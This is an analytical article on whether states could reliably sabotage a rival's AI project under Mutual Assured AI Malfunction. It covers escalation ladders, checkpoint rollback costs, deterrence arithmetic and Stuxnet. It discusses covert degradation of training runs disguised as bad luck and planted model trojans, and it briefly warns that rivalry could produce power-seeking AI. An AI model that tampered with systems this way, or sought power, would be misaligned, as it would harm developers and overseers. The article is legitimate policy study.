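# Could States Reliably Disable a Rival's AI Project? Technical Critiques of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

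## The proposal and its claim that rival AI projects are easy to disable

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence between states competing in artificial intelligence. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid it made for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and this would discourage it from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating counterattack.

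The paper also covers national competitiveness and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but critics have concentrated on deterrence. Much of their criticism concerns an assumption that deterrence depends on, that one great power can disable another's AI project without much difficulty.

### Why a rival would attack, and how

The argument rests on two possible outcomes for a state that builds superintelligence. If the state keeps control, it could develop new weapons faster than other states can counter them, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear forces. If it loses control, every other state is in danger, including its allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that because both outcomes endanger them, rival states would probably threaten or carry out preventive sabotage, and that the threat alone could be enough to deter the project.

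Promises of good behavior do little to weaken this reasoning. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, and even a sincere assurance would not protect against an accident.

The dilemma assumes that the leading project pulls well ahead of the others. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They thought that China was only about six months behind the United States, that AI capabilities were advancing at a manageable pace, and that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become impossible to close during an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Recursion is also their main example of an activity that should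 trigger sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues call any act meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and they arrange such acts on an escalation ladder. The ladder starts with espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building and how far along it is. The next step is covert sabotage, tampering that the target may not notice or may mistake for a fault. Overt cyberattacks follow, then physical strikes on the data centers that house the chips. The last step is broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI.

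In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees two uses for escalating in this order. It gives the target a chance to back down, and it suits an attacker who does not know whether mild measures will work and has to try them before deciding on harsher ones. The second use fits a little awkwardly with the view that sabotage is easy, since a state sure that the milder measures would work would have little need for the harsher ones.

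Stealing a finished model fits the ladder only loosely because it doesn't delay the victim. A defender of the paper, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, says it is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states.

### What there is to disable

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set them in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialized chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust the weights slightly at each step. Fast connections join the chips into a cluster that behaves almost as one machine, so a fault in one part can hold up the rest.

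Faults are common at that scale, so developers periodically save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. After an interruption, they load a recent checkpoint and resume training. Abecassis argues that they could recover from sabotage the same way. Developers track a model's performance meticulously during training, so they would plausibly notice interference before the run ended and could return to the last good checkpoint. By this argument, they would lose the work done since that checkpoint, and they would lose more if they noticed late.

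After the training run ends, the weights are files that their holder can copy, store in another country and use to run the model on other chips. Destroying the data center then destroys the model only if every copy was inside.

The final training run is also only the most visible part of the work. Before it, researchers run many smaller experiments to choose the model's design, data and training settings. Afterwards they keep improving the model, and Abecassis notes that capabilities can advance considerably at that stage. An attacker who ruins a final run forces the developers to repeat a computation they already know how to do. Taking away the chips that researchers use for experiments slows the discovery of methods for the next model, but neither attack removes what the staff have already learned.

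A recursion, in which thousands of AI systems work as researchers, would make the target even wider. The chips running those systems would matter as much as the chips in any single training run, so an attacker would have to reach much more than one computation to stop the project.

### The reasons for "relative ease"

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project, and they described MAIM as the situation the AI powers are already in. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja gave their reasons for thinking sabotage would be easy. Work on the most capable models needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", which leaves their information open to any well-resourced state. The supply chain for the best AI chips is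 so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They most emphasize that a developer trying to close all these gaps soon would use up time and effort it needs to stay competitive.

These points support slightly different claims. Size and heat make a site easy to find and hard to shelter. Lax security helps spies most, followed by covert saboteurs. Blocking the supply chain keeps new chips from arriving but leaves installed ones running, so it slows a project's growth. The argument from the expense of remedies holds only as long as developers value speed above protection. Hendrycks and Khoja give no figure for how long a project would stay disabled, or for the share of a rival's compute (its AI chips and the processing they supply) that an attack would have to reach.

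The two sides also disagree widely on the number of targets. The defender in the comments refers to "few frontier datacenters", while Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both could be right if a handful of sites can host the largest training runs and hundreds of others can do smaller or slower work. The dispute would then be about whether the smaller sites could keep the project going.

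The same defender concedes that uncertainty about whether a maiming attack would work makes MAIM less stable than MAD. The defender thought this was not yet a problem in 2025, given "terrible security" and so few large sites, but that states would eventually have to deal with it. This position is more guarded than the paper's wording suggests, because it ties the ease of disabling AI projects to the state of the industry at the time, which could change.

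### A forecast, a recommendation and a fallback

Part of the argument over MAIM arises because people use the name for different claims. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting how states will behave or advising them how to, and the defender in the comments agreed that this "could have been clearer".

The forecast is that states can and will sabotage a rival who comes close to superintelligence, and that the rival will hold back as a result. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks this into three steps and estimates the likelihood of each, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity. China must expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%), China must then take actions that delay American AI development by at least six months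 (60%), and the United States must then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). The product is roughly 25%. These are one researcher's judgments, and the second combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do lasting damage, so there is no separate estimate of how easy sabotage is.

The recommendation is that states should keep their projects open to attack. Mutual vulnerability is a fortunate fact, on this view, and states should preserve it even when technology offers them a way out. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures for its upkeep:

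- States should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the opening of a war.
- They should build data centers away from cities, to lower the chance that an attack on one grows into a wider conflict.
- They should make AI infrastructure more transparent, for example through inspections of data centers and checks on where chips are.
- They should refrain from hardening, that is, from protecting their projects so well that sabotage could no longer reach them.

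Delaney draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this advice. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want American laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can see inside a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less reason to use missiles. Someone who prefers the race should want hardened data centers, training distributed across many sites, and a credible threat of severe retaliation. The need for this advice also casts doubt on the forecast that AI projects will remain easy to disable, since states would not have to be asked to leave them that way if it were certain.

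Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback argument is that sabotage is worth threatening even if it does not prevent superintelligence. They were answering Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if a rival presses on at any cost, rising interference still shows it how alarmed other states are. If those states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially recursion, the rival may choose safer ones. Defending against sabotage, they add, uses up resources that would otherwise go into research, and a rival that hardens its project while refusing to negotiate gives other states ample confirmation of its hostile intentions.

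This requires much less of sabotage than the forecast does, since an attack only has to be expensive for the target. The last part is the weakest, because hardening is poor evidence of aggression unless other signs accompany it. A state may harden its data centers because it fears attack, and Mazarr recommends that the United States harden its own to calm the rivalry.

### Prevention, denial and punishment

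Under MAD, each side leaves the other's nuclear weapons in place and threatens to retaliate if they are used. MAIM calls for states to act earlier, before a rival has the capability. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They add that it needs to last only some years, until states can move to a verifiable system. They also say it doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, because the people running a project have reason to hold back if they expect sabotage from someone. Mazarr thinks the comparison with MAD is backwards. He argues that nuclear peace came from neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

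The difference matters a great deal for the technical question, because a maiming attack has to reach a particular project and damage it badly enough before that project succeeds, whereas a nuclear reply needs only to do terrible damage somewhere in the attacker's country.

Deterrence by denial dissuades a state from an act by making the act likely to fail. Abecassis's example is arming an ally so that it can better resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens a separate harm, such as economic sanctions that would leave the invader worse off even if the invasion succeeded. Most rungs of the MAIM ladder are deterrence by denial because they target the AI project itself, but the top rung, broader hostilities, is deterrence by punishment.

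According to Abecassis, deterrence by denial is often more stable than deterrence by punishment and less likely to escalate, but it may not deter a rival unless it makes failure almost certain. He expects sabotage only to delay a project and make it more expensive. If he is right, a state that wanted to stop a determined rival would have to rely on the top rung of the escalation ladder, with a much greater danger of war. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rival projects are easy to disable, the state might never have to go that far.

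### Who answered whom

The idea of attacking data centers to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development, and said its members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, the threat comes from rival states rather than from members of a treaty.

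RAND, an American policy research organization, published the commentary by Rehman and colleagues on March 13, 2025, within days of the paper. They argued that the threat was not credible and that neither side could judge the other's progress well enough, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, built on some of those points and listed seven features of MAD that they found missing or doubtful in MAIM. Abecassis followed on April 11 with a checklist drawn from deterrence theory. He proposed drawing the line earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centers, because a rival could more easily see and prevent a violation at that stage. On August 14, AI Frontiers published *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in which Jason Ross Arnold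 argued that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM requires.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered all these critics on September 22, also in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. They argued that many of the criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

In 2026, RAND researchers proposed alternatives to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and modeled the rivalry. Early in the year, Mazarr proposed Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs while they disperse and defend their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem, to deter conflict without slowing American progress. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial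 General Intelligence*, used game theory and reached results closer to the forecast of Hendrycks and colleagues. In his simplest model, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the United States and China both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes made the rivalry worse. When he added the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI, conditions for cooperation could appear.

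## How much delay a threat of sabotage must impose in order to deter

A threat of sabotage deters a state only if continuing its AI project while rivals interfere looks worse to it than holding back. That judgment depends on the damage an attack could do, but just as much on the value of finishing, the chance of finishing anyway, and what the state would lose by giving up. Much of the disagreement over MAIM comes from different assumptions about these last three factors.

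### The conditions that sabotage has to meet

MIRI's David Abecassis set out the requirements in his checklist, which draws on works such as Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. He calls the state that issues the threat the deterrer and the state that receives it the deterred party, and he lists seven conditions for success:

1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, the threshold that triggers a response.
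2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer credibly has the capability to carry out its threat.
5. The deterrer credibly has the will to do so, despite the costs to itself.
6. The threat has enough potency, meaning that the harm outweighs what the deterred party stands to gain.
7. The deterred party responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

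The capability condition requires that the attacker be able to disable what it threatens to disable, and the potency condition requires that the loss matter enough to the target to deter it. A state might be able to knock out a rival's data center for a month, for example, but the rival might be willing to accept a month's delay. Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets either condition. He expects sabotage only to delay a project, and he thinks a delay is too small a loss to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake.

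Abecassis's condition on responsiveness seems easy to meet, since it requires only that leaders weigh consequences at all, not that they be perfectly rational. But he points out that when private firms do the work, a government may let them race ahead because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. Doing nothing can then feel like the cautious choice.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that decisionmakers' beliefs about AI progress matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. He describes preventive attack as an attempt to "halt or impede" a rival's "real or imagined" progress. Writers on MAIM often disagree about whether a state must threaten to halt a rival's progress or only to impede it.

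### Three yardsticks for success

Critics usually ask whether sabotage could stop a project for good. Wildeford and Delaney object that cyberattacks alone may not completely prevent AI development, and that developers could rebuild a destroyed data center or move their training elsewhere. Abecassis requires a threat that all but guarantees failure. He also draws on tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants represent governments. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of such games depend on their designers' and players' assumptions.

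Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a permanent stop is implausible, because progress also comes from better algorithms and better chips, neither of which depends on gathering huge clusters of chips in particular places. Given enough time, developers could push past the current frontier without large data centers. They accept that sabotage or a missile strike could halt work at a particular data center almost instantly, but question how long the effect would last.

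A less demanding standard is that sabotage must delay the leading project by more than its lead. The proponents of MAIM mainly fear a monopoly, and a state that finishes at the same time as its rivals does not have one. Delaney reasons in this direction when he writes that superintelligence has no sharp threshold, so reaching it a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. He thinks the gap in capabilities is what matters. The defender of MAIM who commented beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay agrees, and adds that states have less reason to attack if they are confident that the gap will stay small.

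Other writers, including Hendrycks and Khoja, ask only that sabotage gain time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider delay useful because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI and governments more time to respond. They argue that passing laws, negotiating agreements and adapting institutions are slow, and that faster AI does not speed them up much. Delaney adds that a pause would be hard to sustain for years without good verification, since each side would worry that the other was about to break out and would want to do so first.

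The same attack can be a failure by one of these standards and a success by another. Abecassis concludes that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and he treats this as a weakness, but someone who wants time for diplomacy could welcome the delay. The proponents have also changed their emphasis. Abecassis quotes the original paper as saying that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", which comes close to claiming that sabotage would stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja drop that claim in their fallback argument six months later. Their later position is easier to defend, but it gives "relative ease" a weaker meaning, since a project can be easy to delay and very hard to stop.

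### How large the lead is

More recent estimates of China's lag are close to the six months that Wildeford and Delaney gave for 2025, or a little lower. NDTV reported in 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been around six to ten months. DW wrote in the summer of 2026 that China's lag had shrunk from as much as five years to "just a few months".

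Taken at face value, these figures mean that a rival would have to set the leading American project back by roughly four to seven months to erase its lead. Delaney's six-month threshold falls within this range, although he does not derive it from the lead. The figures are only a rough guide, because the institute's study covers cyber tasks and comparisons of released models miss systems that laboratories have not released. To close the gap, sabotage must also delay the leader more than the rival. If the American and Chinese projects both lose six months, the leader is as far ahead as before. If the two sides in Abecassis's exercises slowed by similar amounts, their sabotage gained time for both but did not close the gap.

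Sabotage might only have to shorten a project's lead, because a small lead may be harmless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but could not dominate one at level 29. The required delay is the project's lead minus the largest lead that others could safely tolerate. For example, if the leader is six months ahead and would need to be four months ahead to dominate, a delay of a little over two months is enough. If dominance would take a two-year lead, rivals would not need to sabotage the project.

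The delay needed to deter depends on how quickly a lead turns into power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one side absolute dominance. Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to absorb such AI widely. Both views suggest that states could tolerate a rival's fairly long lead. An intelligence recursion, however, could make an advantage of weeks decisive. Sabotage would then have to remove nearly all of the lead, and delaying a project with a six-month lead by five months would accomplish very little.

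The attack also has to come early enough. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike will be able to prevent the strike. If leaders believe this, a threat of sabotage gives them a reason to speed up their project as well as to hold back.

If the lead is narrow, the rival may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, expecting that China would make better use of it. They would then concentrate on stealing the results of American research, and an attack could be counterproductive.

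### A decision under threat

A calculation with illustrative numbers helps clarify the difference between denial and punishment. Suppose a state values success at 100. If it races and fails, it loses the money and effort it has spent, valued at 10. If it holds back, it gets 0. When its chance of success is *p*, racing is worth 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 10/110, or about 9%.

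A rival that relies on denial alone must push the project's chance of success below 9%. If the project would have an 80% chance without sabotage, the rival would have to stop about 89% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

If failure also brings a punishment of 200, such as severe sanctions or attacks on things unrelated to AI, the total loss from failing rises to 210. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 210/310, or about 68%, so sabotage would have to ruin only about 15% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Most of the deterrent effect comes from the punishment, which is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on the threat of broader hostilities.

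The example assumes that a successful state escapes punishment, in keeping with Mazarr's point that a state which finishes first could block an attack. But punishment is supposed to reach a successful state too. If the state faced the punishment of 200 whether or not it succeeded, the punishment would outweigh even a certain gain of 100, and the state would hold back at any odds. A state that doubted the threat, however, would discount it. If it thought there was only a one-in-four chance that its rival would carry out the punishment, the expected punishment would be 50 and the threshold would drop to 60/160, or about 38%.

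The value of success matters just as much. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which racing is worthwhile, for three values of success.

| Value of success | Failure costs 10 (denial only) | Failure costs 210 (denial and punishment) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 91% |
| 100 | 9% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 17% |

Abecassis notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the stakes as total. That puts the decision near the bottom of the table, where denial has almost no chance of deterring a state and even the threat of heavy punishment leaves it willing to race at poor odds. James Fearon, in another of the essays by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons to place the decision nearer the top. He argues that advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival whose forces are well prepared, so AI would give it only limited power to coerce the United States or China. If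 Fearon is right, a project is easier to deter, but its rivals also have less reason to sabotage it. This is awkward for the proponents' argument, because the same belief in overwhelming power explains both why rivals would attack and why the leader would press on regardless.

The calculation treats sabotage as a cause of failure, although most sabotage would only postpone success. If finishing late were still worth 40, the state would gain from racing whether or not the attacks worked. A delay amounts to failure only if something happens in the meantime, such as a rival catching up or the state's leaders changing their minds. Denial therefore depends heavily on the size of the state's lead.

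It also assumes that leaders know the odds and care only about the average outcome. If the true chance of success were 5% but they believed it was 20%, they would race anyway. Abecassis points out that states are often averse to risk, so a high probability of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the average outcome favors racing. Fear or ambition could also push them to accept worse odds than usual, and he thinks the deep uncertainty about AI could make them either more or less willing to race.

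### The effect of repeated attacks

A state that carried out its threat would be unlikely to stop at one attack. Suppose, again for illustration, that a rival attacks a project every 12 months, that half the attacks succeed, and that each success sets the project back 6 months. The project then loses an average of 3 months a year and runs at three quarters of its normal speed, so 24 months of work take 32. This resembles the slowdown in Abecassis's tabletop exercises.

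Sabotage stops a project's progress only when the average delay per attack equals the interval between attacks. If the attacker strikes once a year and half the attacks succeed, each success must set the project back two years. If successes cause shorter delays, the attacker has to strike or succeed more often, and either change makes open conflict more likely.

The same campaign looks better when its delay is compared with the lead, since the average delay of 8 months is longer than the gap in most recent estimates. But that average overstates the delay to a short project, which faces only one or two attacks. If the attacks come at months 12 and 24, the project escapes the first one half the time and finishes on schedule, just as the second arrives. It is 6 months late a quarter of the time and 12 months late the remaining quarter, so the average delay is 4.5 months.

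With these odds, if nobody attacks the rival, a project that is 6 months ahead keeps its lead in the half of cases where the first attack fails, draws level in a quarter and falls behind in a quarter. If only a monopoly counts as success, its chance of success is 50%. In the earlier decision, that is far above the 9% threshold for denial, so the state races even though sabotage could slow its project considerably. The same 50% is below the 68% threshold that applies with punishment, so a state that believed in the punishment would hold back.

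How much the attacks help diplomacy depends on how much time they add. If they slow a project to three quarters speed, each stage of development lasts a third longer, and a two-year project takes an extra 8 months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before a better one replaces it. By this reasoning an extra 8 months is useful, but it is a short time for rivals to negotiate and verify a treaty. To stretch two years into four, the attacks would have to set the project back 6 months in every year. The extra time may also carry some risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether a deterrence regime would raise or lower the overall risk, but they warn that states under one might train AI systems to work against their rivals, which could make the systems more inclined to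 seek power.

The repeated-attack example also makes several simplifications. It assumes that losses never overlap, but a second attack on a site that is already idle causes much less delay than the first. It keeps each attack's odds of success fixed, but developers would probably learn from each attack, and the attacker might find new methods. It also assumes that a successful attack delays the whole project by 6 months, but a team can often do other work while it repairs a data center. The actual delay depends on the kind of attack and on how the developers have spread and backed up their work.

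### Whether giving up costs as much as sabotage

Both calculations assume that a state loses nothing by holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state that holds back loses about as much as it would to sabotage.

Their objection removes the 9% threshold from the decision example. If giving up means a loss of 10, the same as failing, racing is the better choice whenever 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is greater than −10, which is true for any chance of success above zero. Denial can't deter the state however effective it is, because failing is no worse than giving up. Punishment deters almost as well as before, because a state that gives up avoids it. Its threshold falls only from 68% to about 65%.

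The objection is less convincing as a description of what a state loses by halting. A state that halts voluntarily keeps its chips and data centers and can use them for other work, so it may lose less than a state whose rival has destroyed them. The loss also depends on what the rival does. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also limit its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. A shared halt would be much easier to accept than a unilateral one.

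Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank racing alone and mutual restraint as about equally good for a state, mutual racing as worse, and holding back while the rival races as worst. On that ranking, even a small penalty for racing would deter a state whose rival is holding back. If the rival is racing, the penalty must be much larger, because sabotage would have to harm the state more than dropping out alone would.

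Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that threats still make racing more expensive holds up in the example. If the project loses 30 to interference and protecting against it, whether or not it succeeds, then even a state that would lose 10 by giving up finds racing worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 30/110, or about 27%. This restores a good part of the deterrent effect, although a project with even odds would still go ahead. Abecassis suggests combining threats with a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, and a share worth 30 to a state that gives up would produce the same 27% threshold.

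Their point about steering a rival toward safer methods is stronger still, because a state can change its approach without giving up everything. Suppose recursion would bring success worth 100 and a slower, safer method would bring success worth 60, each with an 80% chance of success and a loss of 10 on failure. Without a threat, the state chooses recursion, which is worth 78 on average, compared with 46 for the safer method. If rivals threaten only recursion, the state switches once the threat cuts recursion's chance of success below about 51%. Sabotage would have to ruin 36% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, compared with 89% when the only alternative was to stop and stopping was free. The equal-cost objection has little force here, since the state keeps its program. The argument requires rivals to leave the safer method alone and to be able to tell the two methods apart from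 outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected escalating interference. They may well be right, but in terms of the example their argument relies on punishment, because the escalation they describe includes a readiness to go further if the state persists.

A state may keep racing under heavy sabotage because it hopes to dominate others or because it fears being left at a rival's mercy, so its persistence is as poor a guide to its intentions as hardening is.

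## Cyberattack and covert tampering: how much work is lost

Hendrycks and colleagues see two advantages in covert sabotage, which follows espionage on their escalation ladder. Developers cannot predict exactly how a training run will turn out, so they might blame bad luck for the poor results of a run that someone had secretly degraded. A state that stayed hidden would also suffer little diplomatic fallout. Delaney adds that states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with accepted conduct.

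Critics argue that an AI company would lose too little work from an intrusion for it to matter, though they rarely dispute that a capable state could get inside the company's systems.

### Passing as bad luck

Whether tampering can pass as bad luck depends on what the developers monitor. During the main stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of its data, and engineers record the error. The error usually falls along a fairly smooth curve, which they can forecast from smaller runs. A sudden jump or a lasting gap from the forecast gives them a reason to investigate. Abecassis's argument about early detection relies on this kind of tracking.

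It is much harder to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. Abecassis himself notes, in discussing red lines, that developers have not been able to predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. This gives the proponents some support, because if a saboteur weakened a model at certain tasks without changing the error curve, the developers could easily mistake the result for an ordinary disappointment. Broad damage would be much harder to hide because it would show in the curve.

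The saboteur therefore has to limit the damage to keep the tampering secret. If tampering wastes a tenth of the computing in every run, work that should have taken 24 months takes nearly 27. To delay the same work by six months, the saboteur would have to waste a fifth of the computing throughout without anyone finding out why.

A sabotaged run could do more harm if its poor results led researchers to abandon a sound design. Nobody can reliably estimate that loss, and it may be the strongest argument for quiet degradation. Researchers have some protection, since they usually test a design at small scale first and would want to know why the large run fell short.

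### The cost of going back to a checkpoint

When the damage shows, engineers have to find and remove the cause before they can go back to an earlier checkpoint. The delay is therefore the time they spend on diagnosis and repair plus the time it takes to repeat the lost training.

Suppose a training run should last 100 days and tampering begins on day 40. The developers save checkpoints several times a day and keep the old ones. If they notice the problem after three days and need four more to find and fix it, they resume from the day 40 checkpoint on day 47, and the run ends a week late. The table shows how the delay grows when they notice later. All the times are assumptions, including the longer searches for faults that have had more time to spread.

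| When the developers notice | Training to repeat | Diagnosis and repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 days | 3 days | 4 days | 7 days |
| After 30 days | 30 days | 10 days | 40 days |
| At the end of the run | 60 days | 14 days | 74 days |
| After a second 100-day run on the same corrupted data | 160 days | 30 days | 190 days |

Recent estimates put the American lead at roughly four to seven months, and only the delay in the last row reaches that range. That delay assumes that the developers have to repeat both runs. If the second model would have replaced the first anyway, they could skip repeating the first run and lose about 130 days. At the other end of the table, a saboteur who could cause only week-long interruptions would need about 26 successes to delay the project by six months, and the engineers would learn from each attempt.

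The last row matters because a rollback only helps if the developers go back to something sound. A checkpoint restores the model but does not repair the data sets, shared code or testing tools that later runs reuse, so a fault in one of those would return after the restart. Developers would have to trace the fault to its source and work out which earlier results it had affected. They would also have to start a run over if they had kept no checkpoint from before the tampering, although keeping old copies offline is inexpensive.

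Delaney describes a kind of harm that the table misses. China might plant trojans (hidden instructions that change a model's behavior) in an American model, or simply claim to have done so. The United States might then not trust the model with sensitive work, including military work, where a lead in AI would be most threatening. With only a claim to go on, the developers would have no anomaly from which to date the tampering, so they could not be sure that any checkpoint was clean. But false claims become less convincing with repetition, and leaders in a close race might decide to accept the risk. They could also keep using a suspect model for research while they examined it, although its successors might then be suspect too.

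How much a week's delay matters depends on the pace of the race. Seven days is about 4% of a six-month lead but half of a two-week lead. If an intelligence recursion made a two-week lead decisive, even an interruption that the target handled well could change the outcome, as long as the attacker struck in those weeks and kept its own project running.

### Cyberattacks that damage equipment

A cyberattack can also cause physical damage, which restoring a checkpoint cannot repair. Abecassis doubts that such an attack could reach enough of a rival's compute. The chips are spread over many sites, may differ physically, and belong to different organizations, so an attack designed for one operator's equipment might not work on another's. Once operators understood what was happening, they could stop further damage just by turning off the power.

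His point about operators is more convincing than his point about equipment. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, so many data centers are likely to contain similar hardware. Cutting the power also causes delay, since the site does no work until its owners are confident they can restart it safely. Still, an outage at one company would not by itself stop its competitors, and it would warn them.

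Abecassis supports his argument with Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. He writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, as a precedent for covert sabotage.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used mainly international inspectors' quarterly reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* and found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant held at most 8,692 centrifuges at the time, so Abecassis's figure is about right as a share of the whole plant, of which 1,000 is about 11.5%.

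Abecassis's percentage is less reliable as a share of what the attack could have reached. The visible damage was concentrated in one of the plant's three modules. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether Stuxnet had infected the controls of the second, and the machines in the third were apparently not yet spinning. If only the worst-hit module was exposed, the 1,000 centrifuges were about a third of its 2,952 machines. Operators there disconnected 11 of 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), which held 1,804 machines, or 61% of the module. On this reading, the attack did a lot of damage but reached only part of the plant, which fits Abecassis's argument about coverage better than his percentage does.

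The low total may also have been deliberate. Ralph Langner, a security analyst who studied the code and wrote *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) about the attackers' changing tactics, said in an earlier post that they had designed the attack to work gradually rather than all at once. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an older version that targeted only six of the 18 cascades in a module. That version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

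Iran's centrifuges broke often enough to hide sabotage. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, or about 870 machines at the plant's peak size. Stuxnet therefore seems to have added roughly a year's worth of ordinary breakage within a few months. Proponents similarly argue that the unpredictability of AI training could hide sabotage. The Stuxnet case also shows the method's limit, since damage that looks normal cannot be much worse than normal for long.

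### How much time Stuxnet cost Iran

Production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges broke, and it stayed higher afterwards. Albright and colleagues caution that output was still far below the centrifuges' design capacity, so Iran may have missed its own targets. They are also cautious about blaming Stuxnet for the breakages, because they could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment it was built to attack.

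In an update the following February, they wrote that the attack had "rattled the Iranians", delayed the plant's expected expansion and used up part of a limited supply of replacement machines, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Iran Times quotes their conclusion that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. They inferred that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than people commonly think.

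The damage to Iran's reserves could have mattered more than the lost months. The update estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had installed about 9,000, then lost about 1,000 to routine failures and another 1,000 to Stuxnet, which left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. An AI developer with few spare chips would be similarly exposed, although how quickly it could replace lost chips would depend mainly on manufacturing.

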